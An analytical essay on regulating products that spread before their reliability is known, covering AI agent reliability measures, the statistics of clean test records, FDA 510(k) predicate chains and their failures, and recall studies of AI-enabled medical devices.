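# Regulating AI products that the market adopts before they are reliable

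## Why products are adopted before they are reliable, and what regulators can do

Regulators control risky products mainly through premarket review and postmarket surveillance. Premarket review is the set of checks a regulator requires before a company may sell a product, and postmarket surveillance is the work of collecting and acting on evidence about the product once it is on sale. Both become harder when buyers want a product so badly that it spreads before anyone knows how often it fails. Medical devices, automated driving and automated trading have each raised this problem, and general-purpose AI agents now raise it too. These agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many kinds of multi-step tasks with limited supervision. An agent asked to arrange a business trip, for instance, might search for flights, fill in the booking form and pay.

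### Why buyers do not wait

Part of the pressure to adopt early comes from rivals. A firm that waits while its competitors adopt may fall behind, and it may also take their purchases as a sign that the product works. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, tested how rivals' adoption affects firms' plans in late 2025, using about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries. A random half of the firms were told how many similar firms had already invested in AI, which most had underestimated. These firms then planned to put 10.1% of their next year's investment into AI, against 8.3% in the control group. The researchers estimate that for each additional percentage point of domestic rivals a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The effect was stronger in less concentrated domestic markets, as one would expect if firms fear being left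 behind.

These were plans rather than purchases, and a similar experiment in Italy gave a weaker result. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, gave accurate adoption figures to half of about 3,000 firms. Plans to adopt robots rose, but the change in plans to adopt AI was not significant, although the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for longer and found that information about AI's productivity gains and its use in the industry made actual adoption more likely a year later where the respondent had real authority over decisions. Rivalry therefore probably speeds adoption, but nobody has established by how much. A firm that sees a rival buy a product can infer that the rival expects a benefit, but it learns little about failure rates if the rival bought without knowing them either.

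Buyers of AI agents usually cannot look those rates up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built an artificial market to see how people behave in this position. Over repeated rounds, participants chose whether to delegate a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When quality was hidden, participants used AI too much if bad systems were common and too little if they were rare, and they learned only slowly from experience. Displaying each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad systems but did not change how often they delegated. Hidden quality therefore weakens the link between how good AI systems are and how much people use them, which can mean too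 little adoption as well as too much.

When a product fails, someone other than the company using it also often bears the loss. A company that lets an agent handle refunds saves on wages, while the customer who receives the wrong refund loses money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that spends the money anyway may fall behind faster competitors.

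### Reliability is not average capability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies engineers' fairly strict definition of reliability to AI. Under this definition, a system is reliable only if there is evidence that it will keep doing its job for a given length of time under the conditions its makers specified. A benchmark score, the share of a standard set of test tasks that a system gets right, measures capability, not reliability.

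Two imaginary agents that process invoices, each with 90% accuracy, illustrate the difference. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, a tenth of the total, and on no others. Its owner can send those invoices to a person and trust the rest. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice, so its owner must check everything or accept the errors. Its chance of getting ten invoices right in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%.

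Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that separate such cases. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p on that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. The agent that fails only on foreign currencies scores 1, the maximum, because p is always 1 or 0. The erratic one scores 0.64. Their other dimensions are robustness (whether performance holds up when an instruction is reworded or a tool times out), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks set constraints, and how badly).

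Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability on these measures improved far less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended assistant tasks. These results come from only two benchmarks, and some components of reliability improved more than the overall score. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Still, a buyer who infers reliability from a rising benchmark score is making a mistake.

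Failure counts also mislead, because ten reported failures in a hundred uses suggest a much less reliable product than ten in a million. Pan and colleagues point out that AI incident records rarely include the number of uses.

### What a clean test record proves

If a company tests a product n times and it never fails, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n. When the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

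Three hundred tests without a failure support only the claim that a product's failure rate is below 1%. At a million uses a day, a rate just under 1% still allows nearly 10,000 failures daily. To support a rate below one in a million, a company would need three million tests without a failure.

Medicine has long faced this statistical limit. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, was planned with 1,250 treated patients because that number was considered feasible. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the study would have shown only that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds a check on how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. This check matters well beyond drugs, because a product will appear safe if nobody looks properly for harm.

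The rule is also generous to the developer because it assumes that tests resemble real use. That may be roughly true for a device with one function, but people use agents for tasks that testers didn't anticipate, and an agent may take a different path each time it attempts the same task. Its behaviour can also drift as its memory fills or its tools change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating such systems and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether good behaviour lasts.

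After a developer fixes the failures that testing revealed, the kinds it missed remain. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a statistical procedure for deciding when to stop testing. They tried it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions before it could certify, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Grouping failures more coarsely would have reduced that number. But 10% is a lax standard, and the test sessions came from the same pool as the sessions that stood in for real use, which few developers can arrange.

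Risk also grows when an agent can attempt a dangerous task repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test record in which the agent never completes any step of the task can support a claim of low risk for well over a hundred attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

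### Harm before correction

If testing cannot find every fault, the damage depends on what happens between release and repair. A rough estimate is:

**harm before correction = uses per day × failure rate × cost per failure × days until the fault is found and fixed**

The cost of a failure here means the average cost to everyone, including people who never chose the product. A product with 100,000 uses a day that fails once in 1,000 uses, at an average cost of $50 per failure, causes 100 failures and $5,000 of harm a day. If the company finds and fixes the fault after 30 days, the total is $150,000. At the same failure rate, ten times as many uses would raise the total to $1.5 million, and if the fault also took 180 days to fix, it would be $9 million. A product that becomes ten times more reliable while its use grows a hundredfold does ten times as much harm per day.

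Use usually grows while a popular product spreads, so the total number of uses up to the repair should replace "uses per day × days". The table compares steady use of 100,000 a day with use that starts at that rate and doubles every 30 days.

| Days until the fault is fixed | Harm with steady use | Harm with use doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $150,000 | about $216,000 |
| 90 | $450,000 | about $1.5 million |
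| 180 | $900,000 | about $13.6 million |

Six times the delay causes six times the harm if use is steady, but 63 times the harm if use doubles every month, because each extra month adds more harm than all the earlier months together. Finding the fault a month sooner can therefore reduce harm more than halving the failure rate. Repair after 150 days instead of 180 would cut the harm to about $6.7 million, slightly less than half.

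The discussion above simplifies by treating failures as separate events, but many products can fail together. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on three families of underlying model (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so one faulty model update could affect many products at once. The average number of failures could stay the same, but months' worth could occur in one afternoon, when the usual backup may be failing too.

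The estimate also assumes that a repair ends the harm, which is false for a death or for lost data that nobody can restore. An average cost of $50 could come from a thousand errors that cost $50 each, or from 999 harmless errors and one loss of $50,000. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

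Finally, the formula has no term for benefits, so following it would always mean waiting. But people lose out by waiting when a product is good. In one version of the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could see everything relevant about each system's quality, yet they handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

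### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can intervene at five points, and each changes different terms of the estimate.

Premarket review is meant to reduce the failure rate by keeping a product off the market until its maker supplies evidence. The amount of evidence required varies enormously. Under 510(k) clearance, the US route for many medical devices, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Review can catch common faults and force a maker to disclose what it knows. It cannot rule out rare faults, because under the rule of three that would take more testing than most makers could afford. It also delays good products along with bad ones.

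**Conditions of use.** A regulator can allow a product but restrict who uses it, for which tasks, at what scale or under whose supervision. These limits reduce the number of risky uses or the harm from each failure. They suit agents because, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant while a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it runs alone. Supervision is hard to maintain, though, because a person who approves hundreds of correct actions in a row may stop reading them.

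**Payment.** A public body or an insurer can refuse to pay for a product, or pay only while the maker gathers evidence. This slows adoption without a ban and gives the maker a reason to measure failures. It has little effect where users pay for the product themselves, as companies that subscribe to AI agents do.

**After sale.** Postmarket surveillance helps find faults sooner, and a recall (the removal or correction of a product already sold) limits further harm. A software recall may only require an update, which can reach every copy within days, so most of the delay is in noticing the fault. Mirto and colleagues note that EU law already requires medical device makers to monitor their products after sale. How well such duties work depends on whether users report failures and whether anyone knows how many times the product was used.

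**Liability.** Courts and legislators can make companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of leaving those costs to outsiders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case was simple because it involved one customer, a written record and an obvious defendant. Liability works less well for diffuse and untraceable harms, which companies have the least reason to prevent. For agents, courts and legislators must also divide liability between the developer, which builds the model or agent, and the deployer, which uses it. Staufer and colleagues observe that on business platforms the developer cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run an agent, while the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

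## How 510(k) clearance works and where it fails

Before 1976, companies in the United States could generally sell a medical device without premarket review. The Medical Device Amendments of that year made the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responsible for that review and created three classes of device according to risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, class II covers moderate-risk products such as infusion pumps, and class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as replacement heart valves. Congress intended class III devices to need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence from the maker that the device itself is safe and effective. Under section 510(k) of the statute, which gave the route its name, makers of other devices only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they began selling them.

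Congress meant the 510(k) process to be a temporary measure while the FDA classified devices already on sale, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested. Instead, it became the main form of premarket review. The Institute of Medicine found that about a third of devices entering the market, thousands a year, used the 510(k) process, while 67% were exempt from any review and about 1% went through premarket approval (PMA).

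### Comparing a new device with an old one

A manufacturer begins by choosing a predicate, the older device to which it will compare its own. According to the FDA's draft guide for applicants, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the predicate may be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k). Each newly cleared device can therefore become the predicate for a later one.

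The FDA then works through up to four questions:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it fails.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, it is substantially equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, it fails.
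4. If they do not, do the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? If so, it is substantially equivalent.

Suppose a company gives an infusion pump a new type of battery. The pump still delivers fluids, so its intended use is the same. The battery is a technological difference, but it raises familiar questions about running time and overheating, which the company can answer with bench tests. If the company instead built a pump that chose the dose by itself, the FDA would probably see a new question of safety, and the comparison with the existing pump would fail.

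Class II devices must also meet any special controls, which are rules for a particular type of device, such as a performance standard. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had written none for the vast majority of class II device types, so clearance depended almost entirely on the comparison with an earlier device.

The FDA may ask for clinical data, but a 1997 law limits it to the "least burdensome" evidence needed to decide on clearance, and bench tests are usually enough. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review by Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), cites a government audit that found the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for class I and II devices between 2003 and 2007.

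Makers have some freedom in choosing predicates and may cite several, for instance to combine features of two older devices with the same intended use. Their choice may also affect how quickly the FDA clears a device. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 venture-backed firms. Firms tended to get their first product cleared sooner if they compared it with a focused set of established devices. For second products, firms that cited their own earlier device tended to be faster. The study covered only applications that the FDA eventually cleared, so it cannot show whether these choices improved the odds of clearance.

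A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, however harmless it is. Its maker can apply for PMA or, if the risk is low or moderate, use a route called De Novo. A De Novo applicant must show that the device itself is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II, and competitors can then cite it as a predicate instead of having to show the same for their own devices.

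| Route | Devices it serves | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II, with a predicate | The device is as safe and effective as the predicate |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, no predicate | Reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective |
| PMA | Class III | The same assurance, normally with clinical data |

### How equivalence drifts

Showing that a device is as safe as its predicate means little if nobody tested the predicate. When the FDA classified the devices on sale in 1976, its advisory panels assessed types of device and their risks, not individual products. A chain of comparisons can therefore end at a device that no regulator has evaluated.

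Small differences can also add up along the chain, a problem critics call predicate creep. Suppose that each new device is 2% less durable than its predicate, a loss too small for a bench test to detect. Every device passes its comparison, yet after seven generations the device is 13% less durable than the original, and after twenty it is a third less durable. Many real changes are improvements, but none of the four questions requires anyone to compare the newest device with the oldest.

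Surgical mesh, a netting that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, shows how long these chains become. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but a median of 33 ancestors lay behind that predicate, spread over seven generations on average. For 52 of the 74 meshes with a named predicate, the chain led back to a product sold before the 1976 law. The other chains broke off where records were missing. One old product, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

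Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr looked for the evidence behind them. Two dated from before the law, so the FDA's website held no safety data on them. Six more had no public summary of their submissions. The summaries of the remaining three mentioned bench tests but gave no details of the results, and none contained clinical data. FDA reviewers may have seen more evidence, but surgeons choosing a mesh could see only what was public.

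Manufacturers recalled three of the ancestors for serious design or material flaws, and 12 of the 74 recent meshes descended from at least one of these. Timing explains much of this, because the recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, while new meshes cited predicates that were on average only 4.5 years old. A flawed mesh could therefore have descendants on the market before anyone knew about the flaw.

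A device descended from a recalled one does not necessarily share its fault, though. When devices have many ancestors in common, a few faulty ones will be linked to many later devices, most of which may have dropped the flawed feature long ago. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* reports that makers had recalled only 1.6% of 2,118 hip devices for design faults, yet 32 of the 51 devices that the FDA authorized in the year to May 2020 were directly or indirectly linked to one of those recalled.

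Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, did harm patients. The FDA cleared one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. These hips were in class III and should have needed premarket approval (PMA). But the law let class III device types that predated it use the 510(k) route until the FDA moved them to a lower class or required PMA. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing that work, but at the end of 2012 the FDA still had 19 device types left to decide.

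Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry, which records hip replacements and any repeat surgery, reported that surgeons were having to redo ASR XL operations at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the operations had to be redone within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide the same year. By then some 93,000 patients had received a version of the ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. The FDA did not require PMA for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

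A sister product, the ASR resurfacing implant, suggests that devices with the same purpose and a broadly similar form can fail at very different rates depending on the details of their design. In hip resurfacing, surgeons cap the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian figures in which 10.9% of ASR resurfacing implants needed repeat surgery within five years, against 4% of other resurfacing implants.

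Along a chain of predicates, AI software can change in both what it does and how it is built. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next. The researchers considered this a safety concern, though they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

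### Does a recalled predicate predict another recall?

By law, a device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. Most recalls are voluntary actions by the maker, so a recalled device usually remains eligible. Researchers examined whether this matters in two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023.

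*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. (Class I recalls are the most serious, although Class I devices carry the lowest risk.) It identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. It also examined 265 newer devices that had used the recalled devices as predicates. These were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices that had used matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

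The ratio is large, but it does not show that the new devices inherited faults. Makers often cite their own earlier products, so poor manufacturing at one company could lead to recalls of both devices even if both designs were sound. Some types of device are also more dangerous than others, and matching may not fully account for this. After a serious recall, the maker and the FDA may also watch later devices that cite the recalled one more closely, and so find more faults.

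In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied a broader sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They used software to extract the predicates from public documents and counted class I and class II recalls through 2020. Makers recalled 11.4% of the devices. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), an increase of about 81% relative to the average.

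The study was exploratory and reports an association. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, fell in the worst group, which cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. For 280 devices, the extra 9.3 percentage points of recall risk comes to about 26 recalls, out of 4,007 in the whole sample. Even if those predicates caused the entire difference, banning their citation would have prevented fewer than 1% of recalls. Banning every predicate with a past recall would affect more devices, but 94% of devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

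The two results differ in size partly because the studies measured different things. Kadakia and colleagues counted only the most serious recalls, which are rare, so a high ratio can still reflect a small number of devices. Their measure can also miss serious failures. For example, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010) records the recall of an ASR hip part in the middle category, so their study would not have counted it.

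### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the case for the pathway

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had already concluded in 2011 that the problem was the legal standard. It found that the 510(k) process, with some exceptions, is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and cannot be made to do so as long as the test is equivalence to any earlier cleared device. It therefore advised the FDA to stop investing in the process, rather than repair it, and to gather the information needed to design a replacement with both premarket and postmarket controls. Congress has not created such a replacement.

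The same committee did not believe there was a public health crisis. It reasoned that long use of older devices in clinics gave at least some confidence in them. But it found the data on devices in use too poor to show how much harm they did, which weakens that reassurance. It also concluded that nobody had the data to tell whether the 510(k) process helped or hindered innovation.

One argument for the 510(k) pathway is speed. In an industry-linked analysis that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, decisions after 2007 took an average of 4.5 months for 510(k) clearance and 27 months for PMA, although the reviewers found the analysis's methods obscure and open to bias. The FDA has since promised to go faster, and MedTech Dive reported a target of 112 days for the total time to decision in 2027, down from 128 in 2023. If a company had to run a clinical trial to improve a catheter's grip or a pump's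 alarm, the trial could cost more than the improvement would earn, and patients would go without the improvement.

Most cleared devices cause no known trouble. Kramer and colleagues cite a study of 19,873 devices cleared from 2005 to 2009, of which 99.6% had no safety-related recall in those years. Everhart and colleagues found a higher recall rate, 11.4%, but they included less serious recalls and followed some devices for nearly 18 years.

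PMA does not guarantee strong evidence either. Kramer and colleagues describe research on 123 clinical studies behind the approval of 78 heart and circulatory devices. Only 27% of the studies were randomized, and about two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the paper on hip ancestry, argued in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that high-risk devices should go through both PMA and randomized trials.

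The average study in that sample enrolled 308 patients, too few by the rule of three to reveal most rare faults. A trial of that size would probably still have caught the ASR XL, because about 40 of the 308 patients (13%) would have needed repeat surgery within five years, compared with about ten for an ordinary hip. But the trial would have taken several years, and every good hip design would have had to wait as long. That delay seems reasonable to me for implants that surgeons cannot easily remove, but clearly not for a new pump alarm.

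### What the FDA has changed about predicates

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push makers towards newer predicates. It dropped the focus on age after public comment. The agency reasoned that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, whereas recently cleared software is more likely to have modern security features. The decision is consistent with Everhart and colleagues' finding that devices had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older.

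The draft guide of September 2023 took a different approach. In it the FDA recommends that makers choose predicates that

- it cleared on the basis of well-established test methods,
- still perform safely, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions,
- have no unresolved safety problem in their design or use, and
- have had no design-related recall.

A maker that can find only a flawed predicate may still use it, but should explain how the new device addresses the flaw. The FDA also wants makers to explain their choice of predicate in the submission's public summary, which would make chains of predicates easier to trace.

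None of this is binding, and the legal test of equivalence stays the same. A maker also cannot avoid a fault that nobody has found yet, which was the problem with mesh. The guide was still a draft in March 2026, when the FDA's page marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it among documents "Under Construction", along with companion drafts on implants and clinical data. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comment, and for this draft the three years end around December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that final guidance on AI-enabled devices is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

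For some well-understood devices, the FDA lets makers show that their product meets performance criteria set by the agency instead of testing it against a particular predicate. Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications* described the proposal, which the agency adopted in 2019. Fixed criteria stop the drift because the tenth device must pass the same test as the first, but they only work where the FDA knows what to measure.

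### Why injured patients can sue over cleared devices

The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Device makers argued that this blocked patients' lawsuits under state law, because a jury that finds a design negligent is in effect requiring a different one. Under the Supreme Court's rulings, whether the law blocks such a lawsuit depends on how the device reached the market.

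In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient, Lora Lohr, proceed with her lawsuit over the failure of a pacemaker wire that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA had found only that the wire was equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design, so a jury's verdict would not conflict with a federal requirement. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval (PMA) application.

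*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. This device had gone through PMA, and its maker needed the FDA's permission to change the approved design in ways that affected safety. The Court held 8–1 that PMA imposed federal requirements specific to the device, and that the law therefore barred the Riegels' claims that the catheter should have had a safer design or different warnings.

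Makers of cleared devices thus face less review before sale than makers of PMA devices, but more liability afterward. A patient injured by a PMA device generally has to show that the maker violated FDA requirements, for example by departing from the approved manufacturing process. Liability for cleared devices can be substantial. In 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American lawsuits over its ASR hips. But the money came years after the operations, and patients had figures from a registry and an identifiable implant to support their claims.

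## What recall rates show about AI-enabled and other devices

Researchers can use AI-enabled medical devices to check how well 510(k) clearance works, because nearly all of these devices took that route and the FDA publishes a list of them that can be matched with its recall records. Most are for radiology, where a typical product flags a suspected bleed on a brain scan or measures the chambers of the heart. Only some makers clinically validated their devices, meaning they tested them on patients or patient data. If skipping validation lets poor products through, the untested devices should have higher recall rates. Two research teams have found that they do, but this is weaker evidence for premarket testing than it seems.

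### How much testing AI devices get

Clinical validation can be retrospective or prospective. In a retrospective study, the maker runs its software on stored scans whose correct readings are already known. A prospective study follows patients from the time the device is used on them, so it can also show whether busy staff use it properly. If the study is also randomized, chance decides which patients get care with the device, so researchers can see whether those patients do better than the others.

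*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Makers reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%), stated that they had done none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 12 were randomized. The documents do not give a design for the other 259, more than half of the studies.

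The studies also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, and the median sample size was 300 among devices whose makers reported one. That is too small to rule out rare errors. By the rule of three, a device that made no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate of up to about 1%.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (August 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered clinical trial. In three of those trials, the main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

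The figure of 34 is a minimum, because the researchers found trials by following links on the FDA's page for each device and would have missed any trial without a link. (They describe all 34 as prospective, but their own table classes four as retrospective.) Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective studies, including the randomized ones, on a shorter list of devices. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 FDA summaries and found prospective testing in about 10%. That share has barely changed over the years, but the share with testing at more than one site has risen from about 20% to over 50%.

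Prospective testing is therefore uncommon, though less so than 2.5% suggests, but trials of patient outcomes seem to be extremely rare. Not every device needs one, since a program that measures a tumour can reasonably be judged on the accuracy of its measurements. The case for a trial is much stronger when software decides which patients a doctor sees first.

### Do makers recall untested AI devices more often?

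*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), many more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 events. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

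Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a poor guide on its own because the number of AI devices has grown very fast, so many of those on the list were new. A device cleared 18 months before the count cannot have had a recall in its third year, so recalls in any young class of product will seem to come early.

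Lee and colleagues also allow for this by estimating the share of devices recalled at least once by each age. The share was 3.4% after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five. The rate therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and a little under 1% a year over the two after that. Kramer and colleagues cite an analysis by William Maisel of 510(k) devices in general, which found recall rates of 1.3% to 1.5% a year for the first four years. So AI devices seem to have more than twice the usual recall rate in their first year. By the fifth year the difference in the total share recalled is small, at 8.2% of AI devices against 7.4% of the devices in Maisel's analysis. The comparison is rough because Maisel's recalls date from 2003 to 2009.

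The main result is that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises a 4% risk to about 10%.

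Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and almost 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early, and call for more research on this.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw figures look much like Lee's:

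| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None, according to the maker | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Combining the last two groups, as Lee and colleagues appear to have done, gives an odds ratio of 3.1. But the two teams used versions of the same FDA list, so this is closer to a repeat of one observation than to independent evidence. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a recall-prediction tool in which the number of trial patients mattered more than any other factor, was built on Lee's data, so the same is true of its result.

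Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the devices, and most of the gap disappeared. For a typical radiology machine with AI software and no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the maker did not say whether there was one. The hazard ratio for missing information, which compares recall rates at any given age, is 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with no effect.

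The paper nevertheless reports an increased likelihood of recall, because the researchers had decided to count any association with at least an 80% probability of being in the reported direction. That is a low threshold for a model with more than 30 variables, some of which will probably meet it by chance. The finding concerns devices whose makers did not say whether they had done a study. For devices whose makers said they had done none, the researchers list no association that met even this threshold.

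The adjusted figures may also be too low. The model shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms. It also controls for problems reported after sale, which is questionable. If poor testing leads to complaints and complaints lead to recalls, comparing only devices with similar complaints hides part of the harm from poor testing. Some of those reports were European safety notices, in which makers announce corrective action, and these can be little more than another record of the same recall.

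Lee's headline is better supported than Ren's as a statement about association, because the raw gap between tested and untested devices is large and appears in both datasets. Whether testing explains the gap is much less certain.

### Scanners and software

Hardware is a likely alternative explanation. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment, including equipment had the strongest association with recall in the study, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). The FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners with an AI feature, and a maker might recall one of these because the table that moves the patient is faulty.

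Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. If large public companies make most of the scanners, and if adding an AI feature to a scanner seldom requires a clinical study, both of their odds ratios would partly reflect the difference between hardware and software. Neither team published the breakdown needed to check this.

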